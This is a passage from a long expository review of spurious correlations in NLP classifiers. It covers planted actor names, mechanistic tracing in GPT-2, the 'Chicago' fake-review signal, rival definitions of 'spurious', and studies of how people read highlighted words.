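With 24 reviews, Freeman's and Blanchett's names each lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while Streep's and Hanks's made almost no difference. With 72 reviews, all four names lowered it substantially. At 1%, the classifiers correctly labeled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that contained the good actor, so nearly every prediction depended on the name.

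Each figure comes from a single trained classifier, and even with the original names in place, the classifiers' accuracy on negative reviews ranged from 60% to 87%. The threshold of a few dozen reviews is therefore rough. The training set stayed the same size throughout, so it is also unclear whether the number of reviews or their share of the set matters more.

Real names such as "Spielberg" are rarely tied to one label as consistently as the planted ones. To imitate this, Eshuijs and colleagues let some planted names with a frequency of 0.1% also appear with the opposite label. At that frequency, a purity of 80% means roughly 19 reviews with the matching label and 5 with the opposite one. Misleading names still lowered accuracy slightly, by 4 points on average, even though they appeared in very few reviews and their link to the label was imperfect.

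A word's influence also depends on how necessary it is for classification. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews at a rate that rose with the rating, from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. In BERT, the word's average SHAP score in favour of five stars was 1.58. When they cut all the insertion rates by a fifth, the score fell to 0.53.

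After this change, some five-star reviews no longer contained "honestly", so BERT had to learn other signs of a five-star review, even though the mix of ratings among the reviews with the word stayed the same. By the same reasoning, a name that occurs in only a small part of the positive reviews should have less influence than one that occurs in all of them, because the classifier must still learn opinion words to recognize the rest.

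### The route from name to label inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the planted name changes the prediction. GPT-2 splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers that successive layers update. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's numbers separately. The classifier predicts the label from the last token's numbers.

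The researchers used path patching, which replaces part of one computation with the matching part of another. First, they ran the classifier on a positive review containing the bad actor's name and recorded how strongly it favoured "negative" over "positive". Next, they swapped the name for a random one of the same gender and token length, ran the classifier again, and stored the output of every attention head and MLP. Finally, they repeated the first run, replacing one component's output at a time with the stored one. If the preference for "negative" weakened, that component had carried part of the name's effect.

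In 200 such reviews, the largest direct effect came from one attention head in the last layer, with smaller contributions from two heads in the layer before. No MLP had much direct effect on the label. A second round of patching, which looked for components that acted through these heads, pointed mainly to the first MLP. The name's effect therefore takes this route:

1. At the name's own tokens, the first MLP adds information about the name. Later MLPs contribute smaller amounts.
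2. The late attention heads give the planted name more attention than they give a random name.
3. These heads pass a signal from the name to the last token, where it pushes the output towards the label that the name had in training.

Patching can trace the effect's path through the model, but it can't tell us what the information means. The idea that the first MLP retrieves facts or features associated with the actor comes partly from earlier research, which found that MLPs work somewhat like dictionaries.

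GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the values it computes at a name's tokens can't depend on later words. If a review praises the cast and then says the reviewer fell asleep, the signal from an actor's name is fixed before the model reaches the part about sleep. Later words can outweigh that signal but can't change it. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. They used the finding to build a feature attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, and to test what happens when the attention heads are switched off.

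To measure how much of the effect this route explains, they ran reviews with a random name and inserted only the signals that the bad actor's name had produced along the route. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with random names, 63.5% with the bad actor's name, and 72.1% with random names plus the inserted signals. By their calculation, the route reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a substantial part must come through other routes.

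The route was also less distinct when the planted names were rarer. More components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded very differently to the planted name than to a random one. The effect of the rarest names, which are the hardest to spot in the data, is therefore the least understood.

### How an artifact word changes its neighbours

Chew and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes a word's representation. They gave RoBERTa each word on its own, averaged the last layer's output, and compared the result with those for the roughly 50,000 other entries in its vocabulary. The most similar entries, called the word's nearest neighbours, roughly indicate how the network represents the word's meaning.

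In the Amazon reviews where "movie" was tied to negative labels and "book" to positive ones, fine-tuning completely changed both words' neighbours. The neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled" afterwards. Those of "book" went from "library" and "store" to "perfect" and "remarkable".

Training RoBERTa on SST-2 moved "spielberg" among words of praise. Before that, its neighbours included "spiegel", "goldberg" and "iceberg", which resemble it mainly in spelling. This suggests that the name got its positive associations from the labelled reviews rather than from any prior knowledge of the director. However, RoBERTa may represent the name differently within a sentence.

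Chew and colleagues summarise the change in a spurious score:

score = (1/K) Σ |f*(nᵢ) − f*(n′ᵢ)|

Here nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning, n′ᵢ is the i-th afterwards, and K is 100. f* is the probability of a positive label according to a reference classifier trained on data without the planted artifact. A high score means the word's new neighbours have a very different sentiment from its old ones. On a scale that appears to run to 100, "movie" scored 67.4 after training on the biased data and 0.09 after training on unselected reviews. "Film", which had no planted link, scored 0.03 in both cases.

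No such reference classifier is available outside a controlled experiment, so Chew and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier itself as f* when they searched for naturally occurring artifact words. This makes the score less reliable, because any artifacts the classifier has learned also affect its rating of the neighbours.

The drift did not require a perfect link. It also appeared when 80% or 90% of the texts with a planted word had the matching label, though less strongly. And limiting the drift helped. Chew and colleagues added a penalty for moving the network's parameters away from their pretrained values:

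Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value and θᵢ⁰ its value before fine-tuning. Ordinary L2 regularisation pulls parameters towards zero, whereas this penalty pulls them towards what the network learned in pretraining. The score for "movie" fell to 4.8, and accuracy on unselected reviews containing the planted words rose from 53.3% to 91.3%.

Drift is only part of the explanation. Another version of the experiment kept RoBERTa frozen and trained only the final classification step, so the words' representations could not change. Accuracy was still 12 points lower on the unselected reviews than on the biased ones. The final step had evidently learned to use the original representations of "movie" and "book" as clues.

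### Associations from pretraining

A name can also have associations before any labelled training begins. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that the largest version of GPT-2, given only the word "Donald", predicted "Trump" as the next word with a probability of 71%. After a sentence introducing Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34%.

They then had several models continue the phrase "Donald is a" and the same phrase with about a hundred other common or prominent names, and used a sentiment classifier to rate the continuations. With the medium-sized GPT-2, the average negative score was 0.63 for "Donald" and 0.35 across all names, a gap of about three and a half standard deviations. In the largest GPT-2, however, "Alice" scored worse than "Donald", so prominence in the news can't explain every case. The result also depends on the sentiment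 classifier, which was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and could have learned name artifacts of its own.

Associations of this kind can survive later training on labelled data, though such training can apparently also weaken them. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 reading-comprehension templates with slots for two names and counted how often swapping the names changed a model's answer. For RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the answer changed 15.7% of the time in the smaller version and 9.8% in the larger. After training on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles full of ordinary names, the larger version changed its answer only 2.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that seeing many names used generically had weakened the associations.

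The ActorCorr results may show a trace of the same effect. Cate Blanchett's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 5.5 points when only about two training reviews contained the planted name. Two reviews seem too few to explain that drop, so GPT-2 may already have had a favourable association with the name. Ordinary mentions of Blanchett elsewhere in the training reviews could also explain the drop. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a classifier trained with no planted names.

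Pretraining can also spread the link between a name and a label to names absent from the labelled data. Zhou and colleagues began each Yelp review with a sentence about where the reviewer had written it. The place was more often a country in reviews with high ratings and more often a city in those with low ratings. The test reviews used only countries and cities that had not appeared in training.

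BERT's accuracy was 65.0% when the new places followed the training pattern and 38.1% when the pattern was reversed. It had learned to use the category, and pretraining allowed it to assign new names to that category. Someone who counted a particular city's occurrences in the training reviews would find none and could wrongly conclude that its name had no effect.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models are often less affected, but not reliably. In the same study, BERT's F1 score on Yelp fell by 0.31 when "honestly" appeared with the opposite ratings. The drop was 0.04 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.10 for Llama 3 with 8 billion, but 0.56 for Llama 2 with 13 billion. On a dataset of emotions, the 13-billion model was the least affected of the four. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and BERT is older.

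In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 24 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a large model with fewer computing resources. It leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank.

In one experiment, researchers inserted a random date into every IMDB training review of one class, then tested the classifier on 25,000 reviews that all contained a date. A classifier trained with dates only in negative reviews labelled 98.7% of the test reviews negative, and one trained with dates only in positive reviews labelled 98.0% positive. The dates varied, so the classifiers must have learned to react to dates in general.

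A higher LoRA rank usually made the classifier rely more on the inserted tokens when each affected review contained one, and less when each contained many. Full fine-tuning, without LoRA, did not remove the problem, and for two of the five models tested it produced a larger effect than LoRA did with many tokens per affected review.

Mateos Salles and colleagues measured reliance as the gain in accuracy when the test reviews contained helpful tokens. This makes models hard to compare, because a classifier that is already very accurate has little room to gain, however much it relies on the tokens. Under heavy insertion, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gained less than 1 point, which could mean that it relied little on the tokens or that it already made few errors without them. A 24-billion-parameter model from the Mistral family gained 12 points, so size alone does not prevent reliance.

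These experiments also provide little evidence about how few examples are enough, because the inserted tokens appeared in 25% to 100% of the reviews of one class. For IMDB, that means at least 3,000 reviews, compared with 24 or 72 in ActorCorr.

Frequency only partly determines which clue a classifier uses. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages in which two features always occurred together. In one case, all the computer code had Spanish text and all the ordinary prose was in English. When tested on code with English text and on Spanish prose, the classifier classified them by language. The researchers repeated this with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score. The scores correctly predicted which feature the classifier would use in 92% of the pairs left out of the calculation.

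Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language, were among the strongest, while features that depend on meaning, such as whether a passage contains a lie, were among the weakest. Planted marks, including single words, were often stronger than their small effect on the model's average internal activity would suggest. The work is preliminary and did not include tests of people's names.

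The researchers also added counterexamples, in which the two features pointed to different labels. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data. If the same is true of names, a given number of negative reviews of Spielberg's films would weaken the link as much in a large collection as in a small one.

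## When is an odd word a real signal rather than an artifact?

An odd highlighted word can reflect a real pattern, as "Chicago" may in fake hotel reviews. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) uses the word to show how hard highlights can be to interpret. Qu, Guo and Wang later tested whether the pattern holds in other cities.

### The hotel reviews behind "Chicago"

Both studies used a corpus that Myle Ott and colleagues built in two rounds, in 2011 and 2013. It contains 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones.

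Techdirt's *Can A Computer Pick Out Fake Online Reviews When Humans Can't?* (2011) quotes the instructions from the first round. Each worker received a hotel's name and website, had up to 30 minutes, and earned one dollar for an accepted review. Workers had to pretend that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a flattering customer review. Under these rules, a review of the wrong hotel earned nothing.

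To find stable predictors, Qu, Guo and Wang trained their logistic regression ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the reviews each time. They kept a word only if it was among the 25 strongest for its label in all ten rounds. This left 14 words for deceptive reviews, including "Chicago", "luxury", "husband" and "vacation", and 16 for genuine reviews, including "bathroom", "floor", "street" and "Michigan". "Chicago" is therefore unlikely to owe its place to a few unusual reviews. But all ten rounds used the same 1,600 texts, so a word that was predictive only because of how the reviews were collected would also have passed.

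Lai and colleagues explain the link by saying that people who imagine a hotel stay mention the city instead of specific places. This fits the word list, because "Michigan" (presumably Michigan Avenue) is also a place name but points to a genuine review. Qu, Guo and Wang's explanation, that fake reviewers write out the hotel's full name, is compatible with this one.

The instructions may also have contributed to the link. The workers had the hotel's name in front of them and could lose their dollar by reviewing the wrong hotel, which gave them a reason to name it. Any part of the link that came from the instructions would be a dataset artifact. The corpus alone can't show how much came from the task rather than from a general habit of fake reviewers.

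### The test in other cities

Qu, Guo and Wang trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 240 genuine and 240 deceptive reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. One classifier used single words. Another used nine broader patterns (the researchers call them phenomena) that language models had proposed to explain why the 30 words were predictive. One pattern was that deceptive reviews often contain generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

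To measure how well a review r matched a pattern p, the researchers prompted Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, to write a hotel review with that pattern. They then calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the words of r:

P(r | p) = Π P(wᵢ | p, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

In the table of results, precision is the share of reviews the classifier labelled fake that really were fake, and recall is the share of all fake reviews that it caught.

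| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.740 | 0.836 | 0.596 | 0.696 |
| Phenomena | 0.717 | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.751 |

The word classifier's F1 score was 0.88 within the Chicago corpus, so it fell considerably outside it. Labelling every review fake would have scored 0.667. The phenomena gave a higher F1 score than the words but a lower accuracy, because they caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms. Using both kinds of features improved on words alone by every measure, which is the clearest sign that the phenomena contain information that transfers.

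This comparison provides little evidence about city names, since only one of the nine patterns concerns names. The formula also multiplies one probability per word, so long reviews get lower scores than short ones, and some of the benefit could come from review length.

A simpler check gives more direct evidence. When Qu, Guo and Wang trained a logistic regression on the reviews from the three other cities, the names of those cities were among its strongest predictors of a fake. The habit of naming the city therefore transfers, although the word "Chicago" doesn't, since someone faking a review of a Houston hotel has no reason to mention Chicago.

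### Other kinds of fake review

Paid workers wrote the fakes in all four cities, and they may not be typical of people who post fake reviews. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, asked 14 hotel employees to write 280 fakes, praising their own hotel and criticising a competitor. A classifier could tell these fakes from the workers' with 76% accuracy. Employees know what a hotel looks like, and their fakes included the spatial detail that the workers' lacked. If "Chicago" stands in for missing detail, it may be a weaker clue to fakes by insiders.

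Li and colleagues also tested a word classifier trained on the Chicago hotel reviews. Its accuracy was 79.9% on New York hotels and 78.5% on Chicago restaurants, but only 55.0% on reviews of doctors, where guessing would give 50%.

Commercial fakes may be different again. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) used reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. A classifier based on single words scored 87.8% on the first 800 reviews of the Ott corpus but 67.6% on comparable Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels. The filtered reviews used much the same words as the unfiltered ones. But Yelp's filter makes mistakes and may rely more on reviewers' behavior than on their wording, so the lower score doesn't prove that real fakes lack verbal clues. The comparison also gives no separate result for the word "Chicago".

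"Chicago" is an unintuitive but real signal of fake reviews by paid writers who have never seen the hotel. Whether it also signals fake reviews on a commercial website is still unknown.

### "Problems" and "fit"

Some words seem to point to the wrong label. Qu, Arguello and Wang found that "problems" predicts a positive product review and "fit" a negative one. They trained a logistic regression for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 reviews per category, half with one star and half with five. All five classifiers reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews.

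"Problems" is positive because satisfied buyers write phrases such as "no more problems" and "without any problems". The classifier could not represent these phrases because it ignored word order and the researchers had removed very common words, which on most lists include "no" and "without". Any information in the phrase therefore had to be attached to "problems". A model that processes whole phrases could attach it to the combination instead.

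The word "fit" is harder to explain from the words around it. A phrase such as "doesn't fit" explains one review's label, but not why few positive reviews contain "fit". That happens because satisfied buyers rarely mention whether an item fits.

The researchers found such words by using BART, an older language model, to estimate which sentiment a word suggests. They looked for words that BART rated as likely to be negative but the classifier treated as positive, or the reverse, and for words that BART could not assign a sentiment to. BART's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's over 600 words. The researchers kept only words whose removal significantly worsened the classifier's predictions. This filter and the size of the data make chance an unlikely explanation. However, the test reviews came from the same collection, so the links may not hold on another website or for other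 products. For instance, "fit" might well be praise in clothing reviews.

### Rival meanings of "spurious"

Researchers call a word spurious for different reasons. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers, of which only 12 used a causal definition, the usual one in statistics. Far more common criteria were whether the link between a word and a label generalises to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or is one a human would use (53). Some papers used several of these criteria. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about "Spielberg" and still disagree about whether the link is spurious.

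Wang and Culotta use human judgement to decide whether a word is genuine. "Spielberg" and "Chicago" fail by that standard. "Fit" also fails on its own because it suggests the opposite label, though most people would accept "doesn't fit" as a reason for a complaint. The criterion is easy to apply, since two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

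Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and their intuitions are a poor standard for fake reviews. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model emulates human judgement from tasks in which it can discover patterns that people don't know. Sentiment classification is mostly the first kind. Whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel, however, is a matter of fact that people are bad at guessing from the text. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, people reached only about 60% accuracy after a tutorial, while a simple classifier reached 86%.

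Under the definition by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, a word is a real signal if its link to the label holds in the population that the data should represent. "Fit" is a real signal if that population is reviews of car products. "Chicago" is one if the population is limited to paid writers and Chicago hotels, but not if the classifier must also work in Houston. Whether "Spielberg" is one depends on which films and reviewers the population includes. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify the population. No link holds in every imaginable population, so the criterion can't be applied until one is specified.

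Whether a word is an artifact also depends on how the task is defined. A rating such as "6/10" would reveal the sentiment in almost any collection of film reviews, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues count typed ratings as an artifact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from text that doesn't state the answer.

### Should any single word be informative?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should reveal anything about the label. With two labels, this means

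p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2

for every label y and every word xᵢ. Even "amazing" should be uninformative, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would take the context into account. "Spielberg", "Chicago" and "fit" all fail this criterion, but so does "boring".

Gardner and colleagues model how such links arise. Suppose a word occurs equally often with both labels, but the people who collect the data discard a share r of its negative examples. The share of positive examples among those left is

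1 / (2 − r)

In the SST-2 sentiment data, 92% of the texts with "spielberg" are positive. To produce that figure from an even split, the collectors would have had to discard about 91% of the negative ones. Nobody needs to have done this deliberately, since the formula only describes the outcome of a biased process. It also shows why a larger collection doesn't help. The share depends on r and not on the number of texts. (The same model yields a statistic that can help to list suspicious words.)

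Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that the argument doesn't stop at single words. Their example has four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meets the criterion. But a model could memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this requires also balancing pairs of words, then longer combinations, until the texts contain nothing a model could learn the labels from.

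Gardner and colleagues accept that words such as "amazing" are useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their criterion is meant for datasets that test understanding. It does not help someone looking at a highlight distinguish "Spielberg" from "boring".

### Changing the word while the true label stays the same

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two easily confused properties. A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label, and a label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would not change the true label.

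His example is a set of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to receive praise and sushi criticism. Each review has one of four combinations of food and sentiment:

- pizza with praise, or sushi with criticism: probability (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza with criticism, or sushi with praise: probability (1 − α)/4 each

The probability that a pizza review is positive is then (1 + α)/2. At α = 0 the food is uninformative about the sentiment, and at α = 0.84 the probability is 92%, the figure observed for "spielberg". Changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive for any value of α. Eisenstein regards links like this, where a word is informative but swapping it doesn't change the label, as the ones worth removing. They are fragile because another group of reviewers may prefer sushi, whereas hardly any group uses "delicious" as a criticism.

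"Spielberg" fits this description. Eisenstein gives the example of actors, saying that the sentiment of a film review should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" their identities. Sometimes, though, a name does affect the sentiment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, mention a review that says a film was on a similar level to *Titanic*. Replacing *Titanic* with a notorious failure would reverse the meaning, and a comparison with Spielberg could work the same way.

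"Fit" and "problems" behave differently. Change "no problems" to "no benefits", or "doesn't fit" to "doesn't rattle", and the sentiment changes too. Joshi and colleagues describe such cases with two probabilities:

- Necessity: given a text that contains the word and has the label, the probability that the label would change if another suitable word took its place.
- Sufficiency: given a text without the word and with a different label, the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

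A director's name usually scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. A negation such as "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and "problems" and "fit" probably do too, because their effect depends on the words around them. In a substitution test, the model has probably made a mistake if its prediction changes when "Spielberg" is replaced with another director's name, but it may be right to change its prediction when "problems" is replaced.

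The criterion is hard to apply to "Chicago". Deleting the word from a fake review doesn't make the review genuine, so the true label is invariant to it. The same holds for every other word in the review, including "luxury" and "bathroom", because the label depends on who wrote the text. Eisenstein notes that when the label comes before the text, one can instead ask whether changing the label would change the words. The word "Chicago" reflects the deception if the same person would have named the city less often after really staying at the hotel. If they would have named it just as often, the word reflects something else about the paid workers, such as their instructions. Finding out would require the same people to write both kinds of review under the same conditions.

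The table summarises how the three words fare.

| Criterion | "Spielberg" (positive) | "Chicago" (fake) | "Fit" (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person would count the word as a reason (Wang and Culotta) | Fails | Fails | Fails alone, passes in "doesn't fit" |
| The link holds in the intended population (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Depends on the films and reviewers | Passes for paid writers and Chicago hotels | Passes for car products |
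| The word alone is uninformative (Gardner and colleagues) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changing the word can change the true label (Eisenstein) | Usually fails | Fails, but may pass in the reversed form | Often passes |

### Is a director's name fair evidence?

A classifier could reasonably treat "Spielberg" as evidence that a review is positive. A director with a good record will probably make more good films, and good films get more positive reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default assumptions of this kind. Most texts leave much of their context unstated, so people assume what is usually true, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults.

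Names and other incidental words carry information, at least within a collection of texts. When Wang and Culotta removed such words from their film-review classifier, its performance fell by about 20% on sentences where the words were associated with the right label and rose by up to 20% where they were associated with the wrong one. The first group was larger, so combined performance on the two groups gradually declined.

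A word can be a real signal and still get far too much weight in training. Suppose 65% of all future reviews mentioning Spielberg will be positive, compared with half of all reviews. If each word counts as independent evidence, his name should have a weight of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The toy classifier from earlier gave it 1.6 and labelled "Spielberg, boring film" positive. With a weight of 0.62, the sum is 0.62 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.68, so the probability of a positive label is 0.34 and the classifier correctly labels the review negative.

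The smaller weight doesn't show what the classifier is measuring. It gives the review "Spielberg film" a probability of 0.67, although the reviewer has expressed no opinion. That is defensible as a guess about whether the reviewer liked the film, but wrong as a description of what the reviewer wrote. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model could decline to answer or ask for more context in such cases.

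The difference matters most when someone adds up many predictions. If a studio uses the classifier to find out how critics received Spielberg's new film, his name pushes every review that mentions it towards the positive label. These errors all go in the same direction, so more reviews won't cancel them out, and the result will partly measure his earlier reputation. A director's name is legitimate evidence about how good a film is likely to be, but a sentiment classifier meant to report what reviewers said should not use it.

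### Choosing a criterion

The best test for an odd word depends first on what the label describes. If the label describes what a text expresses, as in sentiment classification, a competent reader can usually judge whether the word matters and whether replacing it would change the correct label, so human judgement and Eisenstein's invariance are good criteria. If the label describes something outside the text, such as whether the writer stayed at a hotel, new data from the intended population is a better guide than intuition.

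That population needs a concrete description. A website that lists only Chicago hotels could reasonably use "Chicago" as a clue, provided that its fake reviews resemble those of the paid workers. A national website would need a feature for the name of whichever city the hotel is in. It also helps to know how the data was produced, because the workers' instructions suggest something that ten rounds of testing on the Chicago corpus could not reveal.

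A link can also be stable but unacceptable. Bell and Wang give the example of group names in toxicity data. The link between these names and toxicity labels holds in the intended population, but a classifier that uses it will still penalise harmless comments. Accuracy on new data won't reveal such harms, so anyone who wants to rule them out has to decide in advance which harms count.

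## What do readers conclude when an odd word is highlighted?

Readers of an explanation usually see only the text, the label and a few highlighted words. They have to guess whether "Spielberg" is an artifact or a real signal, because that depends on how the training data came about and where people will use the classifier, and the highlighting shows neither. Researchers have tested how well readers guess, but mostly with odd words other than names.

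### Odd words with and without help

Qu, Arguello and Wang showed 300 crowdworkers some of the odd words from their Amazon classifiers, which had learned to treat "problems" as a positive sign and "fit" as a negative one. For each of four words, participants moved a slider towards positive or negative, listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The slider had no midpoint, so they had to choose a side. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because leaving out any of these words made the classifier significantly worse, but participants did not know this.

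Fifty people who had no help chose the right direction 50% of the time and got both the direction and the evidence right 25% of the time. Random clicking would do as well, since 1/2 × 1/2 is 1/4. Accuracy may have varied by word, however. Some words seemed to belong to the opposite label, so people who followed their intuition would have scored below 50% on those, while other words merely looked neutral.

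The other 250 people, in five groups of 50, had one or two of these tools:

- Distribution: a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many negative.
- Examples: 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contained the word.
- Patterns: up to five common phrases with the word for each label, and three sample reviews for each phrase.

The patterns for "minutes" included "5 minutes to install" for the positive label and "broke within minutes" for the negative label. The word predicts a positive label for car products, where it usually describes a quick installation, and a negative one for pet supplies, where it usually describes how soon something broke. A program found such phrases by starting with the word and adding up to five neighbouring words on each side, until a language model gave the phrase a probability above 0.8 of conveying the label. The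 program then picked frequent phrases that differed in meaning.

The table shows which tools produced a statistically significant improvement over no help.

| Tools | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
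| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Examples alone did not reliably help people work out which label the word was associated with, probably because everyone saw 25 reviews for each label regardless of the real proportions. They did raise the combined score, which suggests that they mainly made people more willing to accept the word as evidence.

The pie chart nearly shows the direction, and people who had only the chart took no longer to judge it than people without help. But the chart doesn't explain why "fit" is more common in complaints. Participants who had only the chart were not significantly better at listing valid situations, and they did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Those ratings improved when people had the chart with examples or patterns. Confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group, so even people who answered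 better did not feel much surer.

Qu, Arguello and Wang warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why. This worry is more serious for artifact words, because a pie chart for "spielberg" in SST-2 would be almost entirely positive and would look as convincing as one for a valid word.

The experiment measures how much valid words puzzle people and what reduces the puzzlement. It can't show whether people can detect an artifact, because all its words were valid, and someone who answered yes to the evidence question for every word would always have been right. A test of detection would have to include words for which the right answer is no.

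### Predicting which words will look odd

Before the main task, the same participants judged by intuition whether each of ten words was more likely to convey positive or negative sentiment, with "not sure" as a third option. Five people judged each word, and Qu, Arguello and Wang combined their answers:

human score = (number of "positive" answers + 0.5 × number of "not sure" answers) / 5

Three "positive" answers, one "not sure" and one "negative" give a score of 0.7. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates of the probability that the word is positive in Amazon reviews of that product category. The method is called zero-shot because BART had no training examples for the task.

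The cut-offs for a word that seems to belong to the opposite label were 0.2 and 0.8, and any word between them counted as odd, whichever label it predicted. Before showing highlights to anyone, a developer could use the same cut-offs to find the ones that need further explanation.

The correlation is probably lower among odd words alone, because the 600 words compared ranged from obvious to puzzling, and agreement on the obvious ones raises the figure. The estimate also covers only what a word seems to mean. "Spielberg" would probably fall somewhere in the middle, and the method would then pick it out along with valid words such as "minutes", without indicating which link is an artifact.

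### Invented reasons for "Chicago"

Qu, Guo and Wang interviewed eight English speakers from their own institution to find out what people think when they see such a word. Each participant judged four genuine and four fake reviews of Chicago hotels. They saw the label a logistic regression had assigned, with predictive words such as "Chicago" highlighted, and they knew that the classifier could be wrong. In another phase, each highlighted word came with a short description, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names.

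All eight were confused when they saw only the words. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted." They still tried to work out reasons, which were often speculative and differed from person to person. When they couldn't, they either ignored the highlights or settled on an explanation that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour.

With the descriptions, all eight participants began to reason about patterns of language, and seven accepted some patterns and rejected others. Eight interviews cannot establish that this is calibrated trust, as Qu, Guo and Wang call it. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a model more when it is right than when it is wrong, so testing for it requires comparing their decisions with the true labels. Participants tended to accept the patterns that matched their own rules of thumb. Untrained people are poor at spotting fake reviews, so the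 patterns that contradict their intuition may be the ones they most need. If everyone saw the bare highlights first, as the account of the study suggests, practice may explain some of the change.

An earlier crowd study with 220 participants provides firmer evidence that the descriptions are useful. Qu, Guo and Wang report that people who had seen the descriptions were significantly better at detecting fake reviews without the classifier's help than people who had seen only the predictive words. But this study, like the experiment on Amazon words, concerned real signals, and people might learn a false rule just as well from a fluent description of an artifact.

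Explanations can also confuse experts. Qu, Arguello and Wang describe a study in which pathologists used explanations based on similar cases. Some began to doubt themselves when they didn't understand or agree with an explanation.

### How people misread the colours

In the experiments so far, readers understood that a highlighted word mattered to the model and wondered why. They may also misjudge how much it mattered. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each. Every word had a random shade of red, though a darker shade supposedly meant the word had influenced a sentiment model more. The workers rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model, from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important).

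If people simply read the colours, only the colour should affect the rating. To test this, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form to the 7,500 ratings:

rating = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentiment) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a smooth curve estimated from the data, and the last two terms account for people who tend to give high ratings and sentences that tend to receive them. The sum is a hidden score, which thresholds convert into the seven ratings. The colour had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly read it, but several factors that should have been irrelevant also had significant effects.

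People rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They rated words in long sentences as less important. They also gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral ones in the same colour, which suggests that they were partly rating how important the word was to them rather than what they were asked.

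This last effect matters most for artifact words. A name expresses little or no sentiment, so readers will tend to rate "Spielberg" below "boring" even when both have the same shade, and so underrate the words that would reveal a shortcut. But the evidence for the effect is limited, because it was significant in this experiment and not in a later one, in which 60 people saw different review sentences coloured using integrated gradients.

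Another experiment, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. A word's position in the sentence also affected how important it seemed, and capitalised words seemed more important. Position had no significant effect in either English experiment. Capital letters might make names stand out, but German capitalises every noun, so the result may not carry over to English.

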